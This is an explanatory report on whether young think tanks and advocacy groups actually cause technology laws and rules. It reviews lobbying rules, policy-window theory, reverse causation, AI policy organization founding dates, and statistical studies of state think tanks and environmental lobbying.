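# How Much New Policy Organizations Shape Technology Regulation

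## What it would mean for a new organization to change a rule

Nonprofit organizations are usually involved when governments write laws and rules on technology, such as those on car exhaust, online privacy and artificial intelligence. They publish research, draft bills, brief officials, run campaigns and go to court. Some are decades old, while others start when a technology or its harms become prominent. Within a few years, some of the newer ones tell donors and the public that they have changed the law.

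Suppose a three-year-old group says it passed a state law requiring data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to register with the attorney general. This is literally true only if the legislature would not have passed a similar law without the group, no other organization would have stepped in with a similar bill, and the sponsors acted because of the group's work rather than deciding first and then looking for help. A weaker claim could also be true and still matter. Without the group, the law might have passed two years later, or without its penalties. Groups tend to say they "passed" a law in any of these cases.

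Here, a new organization is a think tank or advocacy group that was less than about ten years old when officials made the law or rule at issue.

### Think tanks, advocacy groups and the tax code

A think tank is a nonprofit that tries to affect policy mainly through research, proposals and advice. An advocacy group presses openly for particular laws or rules by lobbying, campaigning or litigating. Many organizations do some of both. A policy entrepreneur is a person or group that invests time, money and reputation in getting a particular policy adopted. A senator can be one, and so can a think tank or advocacy group with three employees. In *Policy advocacy organizations*, Gen and Wright (2013) include adopting, modifying and rejecting a policy among the goals of advocacy.

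US tax law instead limits how much a charity may lobby. A typical think tank is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts. The IRS allows some lobbying but can take away a charity's tax exemption if lobbying makes up a "substantial part" of what it does. Because that phrase is vague, most charities may choose a numerical test instead. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the ceiling as 20 percent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes and smaller percentages of the rest, up to a cap of $1 million. A young charity with a budget of $400,000 can therefore spend up to $80,000 on lobbying, and one with $2 million can spend up to $250,000. A charity that exceeds its limit in a year pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that lobbies excessively over four years can lose its exemption.

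Section 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organizations have no such ceiling on lobbying. The IRS allows lobbying to be their only or main activity, as long as the legislation is relevant to their programs. Unlike charities, they may also take part in election campaigns, provided that is not their main activity (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*).

The tax code defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday usage does. It covers contacting legislators, or urging the public to contact them, to propose, support or oppose legislation. It excludes educational work on policy and attempts to influence agencies and courts, so a charity can spend as much as it likes trying to influence an agency rule. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, gives the example of an environmental charity that would be lobbying if it pressed Congress for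 a tougher clean air law, but not if it pressed the Environmental Protection Agency to limit coal-burning power plants.

Private foundations, which fund many policy charities, work under tighter rules. The IRS taxes whatever they spend on lobbying. They may still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they do not earmark the grant for lobbying, and they may pay for nonpartisan analysis. In an IRS example, a foundation's project on pesticides does not qualify as nonpartisan analysis because it gathers only evidence of danger and favors pending bans without giving the public enough facts to judge the other side.

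A charity's lobbying budget is a poor measure of how hard it is trying to change a rule. A think tank, for example, can report almost no lobbying while its staff brief an agency every week.

### From agenda to rule

A problem goes through four stages to become a working policy: officials take up the issue (agenda-setting), someone drafts a text, officials adopt it, and agencies or courts put it into practice (implementation). Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, separates the stages because issues that reach the agenda often go no further and adopted policies often fall short in practice. An organization can influence one stage without influencing the next. For example, a group whose reports put data brokers on the front pages has helped set the agenda, but the law may not have changed.

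For a federal statute, a member of Congress introduces a bill, committees usually hold hearings and amend it, both chambers pass the same text, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. State legislatures work much the same way, with a governor in place of the president. Outside organizations can supply the first draft, suggest amendments or testify.

Statutes leave a great deal open, and specialist agencies set most of the details of policy (Dudley, *Engaging in the Rulemaking Process*, 2021). An agency can act only within the authority that Congress has given it. Sometimes a statute orders the agency to write a rule by a certain date, but more often the agency sets its own priorities. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) lists what may prompt it to act: new technologies or data, accidents, petitions, lawsuits, presidential directives,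 requests from other agencies, and studies by its own staff. An outside group can file a petition or a lawsuit itself, but it doesn't initiate most of the other triggers.

The agency then drafts a proposal, often after informal conversations with interested organizations. If the proposal is significant, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews it. The agency then begins a procedure called notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days. It must consider the comments, but it must base the final rule on the record of comments, data and expert opinion, not on how many commenters were for or against. A persuasive comment can lead the agency to change the text or drop the rule, and a major change may require a second proposal.

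The agency publishes its reasons and its responses to the comments with the final rule. A court can still vacate the rule if it is arbitrary or outside the agency's authority, and Congress can overturn it by a fast-track resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Agencies can issue some documents, including guidance, without notice and comment.

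Since the agency publishes both a proposal and a final rule, anyone can see what changed between the two. The conversations before the proposal are much less documented, and the agency may have settled the main choices by the time the proposal appears.

### Kingdon's policy window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book on the US federal government by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives the best-known account of why some proposals get through. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that usually run separately, rather than a tidy sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options and officials choose the best one.

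One stream consists of problems. Officials could consider a great many problems but attend to only a few. A disaster, a worsening statistic or complaints about an existing program can bring one to their attention. According to *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), even a dramatic event may not hold attention for long unless it reinforces a worry that people already had.

Proposals develop more slowly, among researchers, congressional staff, officials and interest-group analysts. Kingdon compared this community to a "primeval soup" in which ideas collide and combine. The ideas that survive are technically workable, fit the specialists' values, cost a tolerable amount, and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected officials. Kingdon called the process "softening up", and it can take years or decades.

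Politics determines whether officials have a motive to act, through elections, changes of administration, pressure campaigns, and swings in the national mood. President Trump's "ten-for-one" policy on new regulations, for instance, makes almost any proposed rule harder to adopt, whatever its merits.

A policy window is the short period in which the three streams come together, so that officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal and want to adopt it. Once the window opens, it is too late to write a proposal from scratch, and most windows close before anyone has used them. Policy entrepreneurs therefore keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has officials' attention. Kingdon likened entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, instead uses the image of a space launch,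 in which every condition has to be right and people control only some of them. Cairney also argues that entrepreneurs can do more at smaller scales of government, where one person may be involved in all three streams.

Later theorists divided the window in two. In one version that Signé reviews, an agenda window produces a proposal, and a separate decision window determines whether it becomes law. Vetoes and party numbers matter more in the decision window, so a group that was good at the earlier work may have little to offer by then.

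Suppose a three-year-old policy group has already drafted a registration bill when a data broker leaks millions of home addresses. A newly elected attorney general wants to be seen to act, and the bill passes within two months. Perhaps nobody else had a usable draft, and without the group the session would have ended, attention would have moved on, and the state would have no such law today. It is also possible that two older privacy groups and the committee's own staff had similar drafts, and the sponsor happened to call the new group first. The group's text became law in both cases, so we can't tell from the bill's passage whether anyone else could have supplied a similar text.

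Kingdon's account gives several reasons to take the second history seriously. Cairney and Zahariadis write that there is "a deluge of interest" when major legislation looks likely to pass, so activity around the time of passage is weak evidence of influence. Authorship is also hard to assign, because new proposals come mainly from recombining existing ideas, as Kingdon writes in the passages collected in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. And if a proposal needed ten years of softening up, a group that began three years ago must have taken it over from others, or its staff must have brought it with them from earlier jobs.

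However, if most policy windows close without a rule changing, whoever supplies the last thing needed for a change may make a very large difference, even if it is small compared with the work others did earlier. A new organization can do this as well as an old one, although established policy communities may resist proposals from less experienced advocates.

Kingdon's scheme does not establish which history occurred. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics complain researchers have failed to define and measure the scheme's main concepts consistently. A policy window is also rather easy to find after a law has passed. Even when a group gets the policy it wanted, Gen and Wright consider attribution to its own efforts "tenuous at best", since other groups with overlapping aims may have contributed.

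### Five forms of effect

The counterfactual effect of an organization is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the data-broker group had never existed, its staff would have worked somewhere else and its donors would have funded something else, possibly another privacy group with much the same bill. The group's effect should be measured against that alternative, which may differ less from what happened than the group's founders suppose.

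The difference can take five forms:

- Causing a law that would never have come: without the group, the state would never have had a data-broker register.
- Bringing a law forward, or acceleration: the register opens in 2026, where otherwise it would have opened in 2029.
- Changing a law's content: the legislature would have created a register anyway, but because of the group residents can also have their data deleted.
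- Blocking a law: a bill to exempt data brokers from the state's privacy rules dies in committee because of the group's campaign.
- Making a law last: the industry tries to repeal the register two years later, and the group's work defeats the attempt.

Strictly speaking, a group that says "we passed a law" is claiming that the law would never have passed without it, which is the hardest of the five effects to show. Leaks of personal data and elections recur, and they can create new chances to pass the same law. If the law would otherwise have passed in 2029, the group's effect was to create the register three years earlier, which is valuable but much less so than a permanent register. An effect on a law's content is often more promising to look for, because a group can change one clause of a law that was certain to pass. Blocking is hard to credit to a group because it leaves no statute as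 evidence, and most bills fail without anyone blocking them. An effect on a law's durability can't be seen until someone tries to weaken or repeal the law.

A clumsy campaign may also backfire, delaying a law or alarming its opponents into weakening it. When a law does pass, several parties can each truthfully claim that it depended on them. If the bill needed the leak, the attorney general and the only available draft, it would have failed without any one of them. Counterfactual effects of this kind do not divide into shares that add up to 100 percent.

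### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Researchers have approached these questions with quite different materials, and none of the methods reaches all five forms of effect.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Founding dates and records of access to officials | Was the organization active before officials took up the issue, or did political attention bring it into being (reverse causation)? |
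| Statistical comparisons across states, issues and decades | Do laws come more often, or sooner, where organizations are stronger, after allowing for other differences? |
| Experiments and natural experiments | Does a meeting, a briefing or a piece of research change what an official does? |
| Text tracing | Whose wording ended up in the bill or the law? |
| Comments to agencies | Did a rule move toward an organization's request between the proposal and the final version? |
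| Case histories | Which explanation of a single law best fits the record, when each rival predicts different evidence (process tracing)? |

Matching text can show that an organization supplied the wording of a law, but not whether the law depended on the organization. Experiments isolate causes much better, but they usually test something far smaller than the passage of a law, such as the effect of one message on one legislator. Most of the available studies also group old and new policy organizations together, so their findings may not apply to new ones. An organization that has spent forty years building a membership, a reputation and a list of former staff in government may owe its influence to those advantages, which a three-year-old group lacks.

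## Whether organizations arrive before or after political attention

An organization's founding date is usually easy to find, and it rules out some claims. A group that started in March can't have inspired a bill that a senator introduced in January, although it may still have changed the bill's content. It is harder to judge a group that started a year or two before a law passed. Its founders may have drawn officials' attention to the problem, or there may be reverse causation, where the founders could raise money because officials and journalists were already interested.

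### How useless groups can look effective

Suppose a researcher follows 100 areas of technology policy for five years. Officials pay close attention to 50 of them and little attention to the other 50. New groups start in 40 of the high-attention areas but only 10 of the low-attention ones, because founders and donors read the same news as legislators. The groups have no effect, so a law passes in half of the high-attention areas and a tenth of the low-attention areas, whether or not there is a group.

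| | Areas with a new group | Laws passed in them | Areas without one | Laws passed in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High attention | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Low attention | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| All areas | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 9 (18%) |

Based on the totals alone, laws pass more than twice as often in areas with a new group. In 21 areas, a group can truthfully tell its donors that it worked on an issue and a law followed.

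The difference disappears if the researcher compares areas that got the same amount of attention, but attention is hard to measure. Suppose she classifies areas by the number of hearings that legislators hold, and this misclassifies a fifth of the areas with a group and a fifth of those without. Among the areas she labels high-attention, laws pass in 48 percent of those with a group and 30 percent of those without. Among the areas she labels low-attention, the figures are 30 and 12 percent. Her adjustment removes only 6 of the 24 percentage points, and the remaining 18 are still spurious.

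### Lobbying registrations and congressional hearings

Political attention seems to attract organizations. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists in Washington must report which issue areas they work on. In 2005, four political scientists compared more than 45,000 of these reports, from 1996 to 2000, with the number of congressional hearings on the same subjects. Two of them later extended the work with new co-authors in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues), which covered 56 issue areas over 16 half-year periods.

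They expected organizations to follow hearings because lobbying on a neglected issue is risky. Members of Congress introduce more than 8,000 bills in each two-year term, and about 400 become law. A hearing is a sign that Congress may act on an issue, so lobbying on it is less likely to be wasted effort.

An area with 20 more hearings had about 36 more organizations registered to lobby on it, while the average area had 113. Much of this difference comes from lasting differences between subjects, since health care always has more hearings and more lobbyists than commodities. The researchers therefore controlled for the number of organizations registered in the previous half-year, which alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation. With that control, each extra hearing was associated with 0.18 more organizations, or three to four for every 20 hearings. The 2005 estimate of 0.25 was statistically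 weak and came from only 42 observations. Hired lobbying firms respond more, at about two extra firms per hearing, because a client can hire a firm much faster than it can open a Washington office.

The estimate of 0.18 covers only the change within one half-year, and organizations that register tend to stay registered, so the effect accumulates. If Congress held 20 extra hearings in every half-year for five years, the model would imply about 33 more organizations by the end. The uncertainty is large (roughly 11 to 55), but a response of that size is enough to create a misleading correlation between organizations and laws.

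The correlation is better established than the direction of cause. The study counted hearings and registrations in the same half-year, so lobbyists may have asked for some of the hearings. Baumgartner and colleagues cite two findings that are harder to explain that way. Hearings in Congress led to more lobbying on the same subjects in state capitals, even after accounting for state legislatures' own activity, and state groups are unlikely to have caused many hearings in Washington. Older Americans also became much more active in politics after the government created Social Security.

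A lobbying register shows when an organization first appears in it, not when it was founded. A forty-year-old trade association that takes an interest in AI therefore looks like a new arrival. A new group may be missing, because the law initially required reports only from organizations that spent more than about $20,000 on lobbying in six months. The law also exempted routine contact with agency staff below the senior ranks.

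Organizations also have some influence on political attention. In *Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy*, Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2010) linked congressional attention between 1961 and 1990 to the environmental movement's activity, particularly the growth of its national organizations. Attention and organizations probably increase each other. If so, a simple count of either one will exaggerate its effect on the other.

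### Why think tanks start

*Demanding Information* (Bertelli and Wenger 2009) makes a similar argument about the origins of think tanks, which rarely appear in lobbying registers. It argues that members of Congress who debate in committee want research that supports the positions they already hold, and political entrepreneurs set up think tanks to provide it. Members want more of this research when the parties are further apart, so polarization should lead to more think tanks.

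Bertelli and Wenger tested this with data on about 350 American think tanks from 1903 to 2003. They compared the number of new think tanks with the ideological distance between the parties in the House, controlling for market conditions that affect the cost of funding a think tank. More think tanks started as polarization rose, and the result held under several assumptions about the long-run trend.

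The evidence is indirect, because two things that both rose late in the century can easily correlate without being related, and polarization is only a proxy for members' demand for research. Congress's budget cuts to its own analytical offices provide better evidence. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* describes a surge in think-tank witnesses after the cuts of the mid-1990s, and another rapid increase alongside further cuts in the mid-2000s. Members apparently turned to think tanks to replace the analysis they had lost.

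If this account is right, a citation in a committee debate is weak evidence of influence. A member who asks a two-year-old think tank for a study supporting her bill has already made up her mind. The study may still help her persuade colleagues, but someone would have to show that it did.

### Whether young organizations get heard

A new group can affect a law only if someone with power over that law pays attention to the group's work. In *Institutionalized Pluralism*, Grossmann (2006) counted how often 1,710 Washington organizations appeared in political news, congressional testimony, presidential papers, agency rules and court documents between 1995 and 2004. He included advocacy groups, professional associations and unions, but not businesses or their trade associations. The organizations testified 4.7 times on average, but 628 never testified.

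Older organizations got more media mentions. With staff size and other characteristics held constant, an extra thirty years of age was associated with about 43 percent more mentions. Two extra political staff were associated with about 50 percent more, so a young group with more staff could in principle make up for its age. Among groups organized around an issue, which most resemble new technology policy groups, Grossmann found no statistically significant effect of age on media mentions.

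An organization's age mattered less in Congress than in agencies and courts. Among organizations active in each venue, being thirty years older was associated with 16 percent more testimony in Congress, 53 percent more mentions in agency rules and decisions, and 80 percent more mentions in federal court documents. A young organization may therefore find it easier to testify in Congress than to participate regularly in rulemaking.

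These estimates probably make young groups look somewhat weaker than they were. An organization that started in 2001 had only four years to collect mentions, while older groups had ten. Grossmann also treats prominence as a precondition for influence, and a group can testify often without changing anything.

He later developed the work into a book, *The Not-So-Special Interests*. In the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), he writes that time in Washington and the number of in-house lobbyists best predict which organizations become prominent. Campaign contributions and hired lobbying firms are weaker predictors. His example is AARP, which represents older Americans and had 19 million members. Both the Bush and Obama administrations shaped parts of their health care bills to win its endorsement. Rival groups have occasionally spent heavily, but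 he thinks they have little chance of replacing it.

In Grossmann's data, think tanks testified before Congress about four times as often as otherwise similar organizations. He identified them from interviews by Andrew Rich, so the label may partly reflect how well known they already were. According to the political scientist R. Kent Weaver's summary of Rich's 2004 book on think tanks, their efforts to make ideas more timely and visible often reduce their credibility. This seems especially serious for new think tanks, which have little credibility to lose when they rush out a paper during a policy window.

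Expertise can also get an organization invited. Ganz and Soule studied every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014, as they describe in LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*. About one more environmental organization testified when a hearing concerned a specific bill than when it was exploratory or investigatory, a larger increase than for other kinds of organizations. At a July 2011 hearing on bills to protect tigers, apes and other species, four of the six witnesses came from environmental organizations. One was the Ian Somerhalder Foundation, which the actor had started only the previous December.

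Ganz and Soule did not test whether an organization's age mattered, and their main examples of expert groups, such as the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society, are very old. The timing also fits the idea that organizations follow political attention, since committees invited more witnesses from expert groups once there was a bill to discuss, and by then someone had already put the issue on the agenda.

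### Groups that closed

Most lists of policy organizations leave out those that failed. This creates survivorship bias, because the organizations that last long enough to be studied differ from the full set that started. Suppose 100 groups start and 10 of them see a law they wanted pass. All 10 survive, while 54 of the other 90 lose their funding and close. A researcher who later uses a directory will find 46 groups and calculate a success rate of 22 percent, although the rate among all 100 was 10 percent.

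The same process may explain part of the link between age and prominence. If groups that nobody listens to tend to close, the old groups that remain will be unusually prominent, even if no group becomes more prominent as it ages.

A recent list of surviving think tanks will also exaggerate how much the rate of new foundings rose, because think tanks that started in the 1930s have had longer to disappear than those that started in the 1990s. Bertelli and Wenger acknowledge that their data came from a single point in time, but they believe they identified nearly all the think tanks that started, partly because scholars broadly agree on which ones existed through the 1950s.

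### AI policy organizations by founding year

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 45 organizations that work on AI policy, governance and advocacy, with the year each began. Three are government offices and two are companies, which leaves 40. The list dates one of these, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to 2024, but it began in 2000. With that date corrected, 24 of the 40 began before 2023, five in 2023, nine in 2024 and two in the first nine months of 2025. The average rose from fewer than three new organizations a year in 2020–2022 to seven a year in 2023–2024.

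Government activity grew much faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 18 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. States passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Federal AI regulations, including executive orders, rose from one in 2016 to 58 in 2025, although many of the recent ones loosened earlier policy.

Lobbying followed a similar path. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 through 2022 and then rose sharply, to more than 3,500 in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites a count of 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, nearly triple the number in 2022.

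More than half of the listed organizations were founded before the surge in political attention, so the founding dates don't support the idea that attention created the whole field. But the most common founding year was 2024, after the jump in hearings. Groups founded that year joined an already crowded debate, so there is little reason to credit them with putting AI on the agenda, though they could still have affected particular laws.

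The list has no column for closures, so it may miss early groups that failed and overstate the recent acceleration. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* found organizations partly with an AI search tool and then checked their websites, but readers pointed out missing ones. A revised version lists 49 organizations.

Even a complete list would not rule out a common cause. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave legislators a reason to hold hearings and donors a reason to fund new groups. Hearings and organizations could both have multiplied afterward without much affecting each other.

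## Statistical comparisons across states, issues and decades

A shock such as the release of ChatGPT reaches every US state at about the same time. If the states where policy organizations grew most change their laws sooner or further than others, the shock alone can't explain the difference. Researchers have made such comparisons for tax policy, environmental law and school reform. The results apply only indirectly to technology, but one of the studies includes many organizations less than ten years old.

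### Free-market think tanks in 45 states

In 1985 the United States had five think tanks that each promoted free-market policies in a single state, and 25 years later it had 55. Leeson, Ryan and Williamson (2012), in *Think tanks*, tested whether state policies moved in the direction these organizations wanted. Their sample covers 51 think tanks in 45 states from 1997 to 2009. Forty-six of the think tanks started in 1987 or later, including 21 that started in 1997 or later. The 51 think tanks were less than ten years old in about 43 percent of the years they existed during the study, counting each think tank's years separately.

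Leeson and colleagues measured activity by money. They took each think tank's annual spending from its tax filings and divided it by the state's population. The average was about $100 per 1,000 residents, or ten cents a person, which comes to $500,000 a year in a state of five million. They then estimated this equation:

$$\text{Policy}_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{Spending}_{i,t-j} + \phi_t + u_i + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

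Here $i$ is a state, $t$ is a year, and $j$ is a lag of one, two, three or four years. The constant $\alpha$ sets a baseline. The year effect $\phi_t$ accounts for anything that affects all states equally in a given year, such as a national recession. The state effect $u_i$ accounts for permanent differences between states, such as Texas's lack of an income tax. The error term $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ covers everything else.

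The coefficient $\beta$ measures how much a policy differs when a think tank has spent one more dollar per 1,000 residents. Suppose Ohio's think tank doubles its spending in 2000 and Indiana's spends the same as before. With a lag of three years, the model compares how far the two states' policies had moved apart by 2003. The model includes lags because a report takes time to influence anyone and a legislature takes time to act. Leeson and colleagues had no theory of how long this should take, so they tried all four lags.

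They chose eight policy measures after reading the think tanks' mission statements:

- the sales tax rate, and the bottom and top rates of state income tax
- total state spending per resident, and spending on education and on welfare
- the number of state employees per 1,000 residents, and their wages

The think tanks wanted all eight to be lower, so $\beta$ should be negative if they had any success.

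Eight measures and four lags give 32 estimates. Only two passed even the loosest test of statistical significance used, which an estimate would pass by chance about one time in ten. About three would therefore be expected to pass if think tanks had no effect. Both significant results concern the sales tax. With a one-year lag, an extra $100 per 1,000 residents was associated with a sales tax rate 0.09 percentage points lower, against an average rate of 4.76 percent. With a two-year lag, the rate was 0.07 points higher. That second result may be a misprint, because it becomes negative, with an identical standard error, after controlling for state income. Even if both results are negative, two out of 32 is weak evidence that think tanks have an effect.

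However, a weak result can mean that the think tanks had no effect or that the data were too noisy to reveal one. The table gives estimates for the longest lag, four years, calculated from Leeson and colleagues' coefficients and standard errors. Each row shows the difference associated with an extra $100 of spending per 1,000 residents, which would roughly double the average.

| Policy | Estimated difference, as a share of the average | 95 percent range |
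|---|---|---|
| Sales tax rate | −1% | −3% to +2% |
| Bottom income tax rate | −10% | −28% to +9% |
| Top income tax rate | −8% | −21% to +6% |
| Total spending per resident | −1% | −3% to +2% |
| Education spending per resident | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Welfare spending per resident | +2% | −1% to +6% |
| State employees per 1,000 residents | −2% | −4% to +1% |
| State employees' wages | +1% | −5% to +6% |

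These ranges are wide compared with what a think tank costs. At the low end of the range for total spending, an extra $500,000 of think-tank spending would lead to a cut of about $145 per resident, or more than $700 million a year in a state of five million. The data provide no evidence of an effect that large but can't rule it out, and a donor could consider even a hundredth of it a success. The results do count against the idea that these think tanks routinely transformed state budgets within four years.

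### Why the comparison could still mislead

Leeson and colleagues say that they found correlations, not causes. Think tanks may open where donors and voters already favor free markets. The state effect removes this problem if a state's politics stay the same, but not if they change. A state that is moving to the right may attract a think tank and cut taxes anyway, which would make the think tank look effective. The bias can also make a useful think tank look ineffective. If a tax increase angers local businesspeople enough that they fund a think tank, think tank spending will rise along with taxes.

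The usual remedy is an instrument, meaning something that changes how much think tanks spend but has no other connection to policy. None of the several instruments tested predicted think-tank spending well enough to be useful. Adding controls for state income and Republican strength in the legislature made the link with lower sales taxes somewhat more consistent and changed almost nothing else.

They next asked whether think tanks affect public opinion, which might then change policy over decades. They compared average think-tank spending in 1997–2002 with answers to national surveys in 2003–2008. In states where think tanks spent more, residents were less favorable to government welfare programs and to intervention in markets. An extra $100 per 1,000 residents was associated with a difference of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spending had no clear relationship with attitudes to taxes or with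 an overall index of attitudes.

The evidence on opinion is weaker than the evidence on policy. Opinions changed too slowly to follow each state over time, so the study compared 35 to 40 states with each other once, without controls. Residents of the high-spending states may have held these views before any think tank opened there, which is the problem the state effects were meant to solve.

Leeson and colleagues also report that "lobby groups" had a stronger relationship with policy than think tanks, and suggest that this is because the law lets such groups lobby directly. But they measure lobbying by donations to candidates for state office from ideological groups, single-issue groups and unions, and a group can lobby hard without giving candidates any money. The statistical contrast is also modest. Of 112 estimates for these donors, 18 were significant at the loosest level, where chance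 alone would produce about 11. Some of the results were odd. For example, donations from anti-tax groups were associated with lower education spending after two years but higher education spending after four. This evidence is too weak to conclude that a new technology group should become an advocacy group instead of a think tank.

### The environmental movement and Congress

The record for environmental groups is longer. The number of new national groups surged after 1965, peaked in 1970 and stayed high through the 1980s, so many of them were young when Congress passed the main environmental laws. The Environmental Protection Agency began work in 1970, too early for most of these groups to have had much influence on its creation.

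In *Environmental Movements*, Johnson summarizes his research on 862 national organizations between 1965 and 2003. Congress held more hearings on the environment when the environmental movement was larger, but the movement's size had no significant direct effect on the number of laws passed. Congress held more hearings and passed more laws when the movement was more diverse, covering a wider range of issues and combining lobbying with direct action.

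If that pattern is causal, a new group may matter more when it does something that the existing groups don't. A tenth privacy organization that publishes the same kind of report as the other nine adds to the movement's size, while one that can sue also adds to its diversity. But this extrapolates from whole movements to single groups, a step Johnson did not test.

The 2010 paper by Johnson and colleagues, which linked organizations to congressional attention, also examined laws. An earlier version by Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, in *Where and How Do Movements Matter?*, describes the method in detail. For each year from 1961 to 1990, they counted environmental hearings, environmental laws and active national groups. They also collected 482 environmental events from the *New York Times* and sorted them into protests, such as marches, and "institutional" activity, such as lawsuits and press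 conferences. They controlled for public opinion, media coverage, air pollution, elections and the strength of the Democratic Party, among other factors.

Johnson and colleagues found that the number of organizations predicted hearings, even after they controlled for the previous year's hearings. It also predicted laws, but not once they added the previous year's hearings to the model. In the published version, they found evidence of a direct influence on laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high.

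Finding no direct effect doesn't rule out an indirect one. Suppose ten new groups persuade Congress to hold five more hearings, and those hearings lead to one more law. The groups caused the law, but a model that holds hearings constant will show an effect of hearings and no direct effect of the groups. Johnson and colleagues recognize this, and suggest that the movement influenced laws indirectly by getting its issues onto the agenda. But hearings may also reflect something else, such as a new committee chair who wants both hearings and laws, in which case controlling for them is right. We can't tell from the yearly totals which explanation is correct.

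The data also cover only thirty years, and the full model uses about ten explanatory variables. The finding that protest and institutional activity work best together depends on the few years that had a lot of both. It also relies on what a newspaper chose to cover, and reporters are more likely to notice a march than a quiet meeting with congressional staff.

### Following bills instead of years

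Olzak, Soule and colleagues (2016), in *Friends or Foes?*, made up for the small number of years by following more than 12,000 environmental bills from 1973 to 1996. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely an event is in each period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Bills became law faster when there were more environmental lobbying organizations, but protest by constituents made no difference to how fast they passed. Bills also did better when the sponsor's voting record on the environment was close to the middle of Congress.

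This appears to contradict the finding that the movement's size has no direct effect on laws. However, the two studies measure different things:

- Johnson and colleagues counted all national environmental groups, including ones that rarely went near Congress, while Olzak and colleagues counted groups that lobbied.
- A yearly total of laws depends partly on how many bills members introduce. A study of bills takes their introduction as given and asks what happens next.
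- The bill study starts in 1973, after the first wave of major environmental laws, and continues six years longer.

The lobbying organizations may therefore have helped bills through Congress even though a larger movement did not, by itself, produce more laws. Both lines of research agree fairly well about protest. Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, also found that protest had no direct effect on whether laws passed between 1961 and 1990.

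A bill in Congress dies at the end of the two-year term, so a higher rate of enactment mostly means that more bills pass, and calling the result "faster" is a bit misleading. Suppose a bill has a 0.2 percent chance of becoming law each month. Over 24 months, 4.7 percent of such bills will pass. If lobbying raises the monthly chance to 0.3 percent, 7 percent will pass. Some of the extra laws might have passed in the next Congress anyway if a member reintroduced the bill, in which case lobbying brought them forward by about two years. Others might never have passed. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to follow proposals across several Congresses rather than single bills.

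Part of the relationship may be reverse causation, since lobbying also rises when Congress is already active on an issue. The finding is still the best statistical evidence in this literature that organizations help get laws passed, but it doesn't show whether young organizations contributed.

The size of political effects is uncertain even for whole movements. Amenta et al. (2010) reviewed a decade of research on the political consequences of social movements, including 45 articles in leading sociology journals. They concluded that the largest movements had mattered, but the research did not establish how much.

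### Ideas that spread from place to place

States often pass a law after several other states have. Organizations in the late states can easily claim credit for what was really imitation, so a researcher needs to know whether a state with an active advocate passed the law earlier than a similar state without one.

Mintrom's *Policy entrepreneurs and the diffusion of innovation* (1997) compares the 48 contiguous states from 1987 to 1992 on school choice, the policy of letting parents choose among schools instead of assigning children by address. It analyzes legislative consideration and approval separately. Mintrom found that states with policy entrepreneurs were more likely to consider school choice, and more likely to approve it, after controlling for other explanations.

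This result is more encouraging for advocates than the think-tank study. It concerns people promoting one particular idea rather than organizations with many aims, so it is closer to the kind of claim a new group makes. But policy entrepreneurs can choose their states, and they have good reason to choose ones where the governor is sympathetic or legislators already want change. They are also easier to find where their idea made progress, since advocates whose proposals failed leave fewer records. An entrepreneur may also be an individual, including one with decades of experience, so the result can't be read as an estimate for new organizations.

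Countries also follow each other in adopting policies, and the organizations may spread along with the policies. The number of international nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) rose sharply during much of the twentieth century, and Schofer and Longhofer (2020), in *Global Rise of NGOs*, write that the international community has heavily supported local NGOs, especially in recent decades. Longhofer and Schofer (2009) had earlier traced the growth of domestic environmental groups partly to worldwide forces.

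Suppose an international body encourages a country to adopt a privacy law and also funds a local privacy group. The group opens in 2020 and the law passes in 2022. The same outside pressure may have produced both, so a comparison of dates could wrongly credit the group with the law. Year effects like those in the think-tank model would remove this problem if the pressure reached every country at once, but not if it reached one country in 2020 and another in 2024, with a new group and a new law following each time.

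Democracy creates a similar difficulty, because free countries make it easier to run an environmental group and their political systems also favor stronger environmental policy without such groups. Böhmelt, Bernauer and Koubi, in *The marginal impact of ENGOs in different types of democratic systems*, therefore warn that the groups' additional effect may be smaller than most people suppose. Sommer (2021), in *Domestic autonomy and environmental international non-governmental organizations*, describes inconsistent findings on whether international environmental groups reduce forest loss. Reducing forest loss is a harder test of influence than getting a law passed, because a government can pass a law and then ignore it.

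### How often policy changes at all

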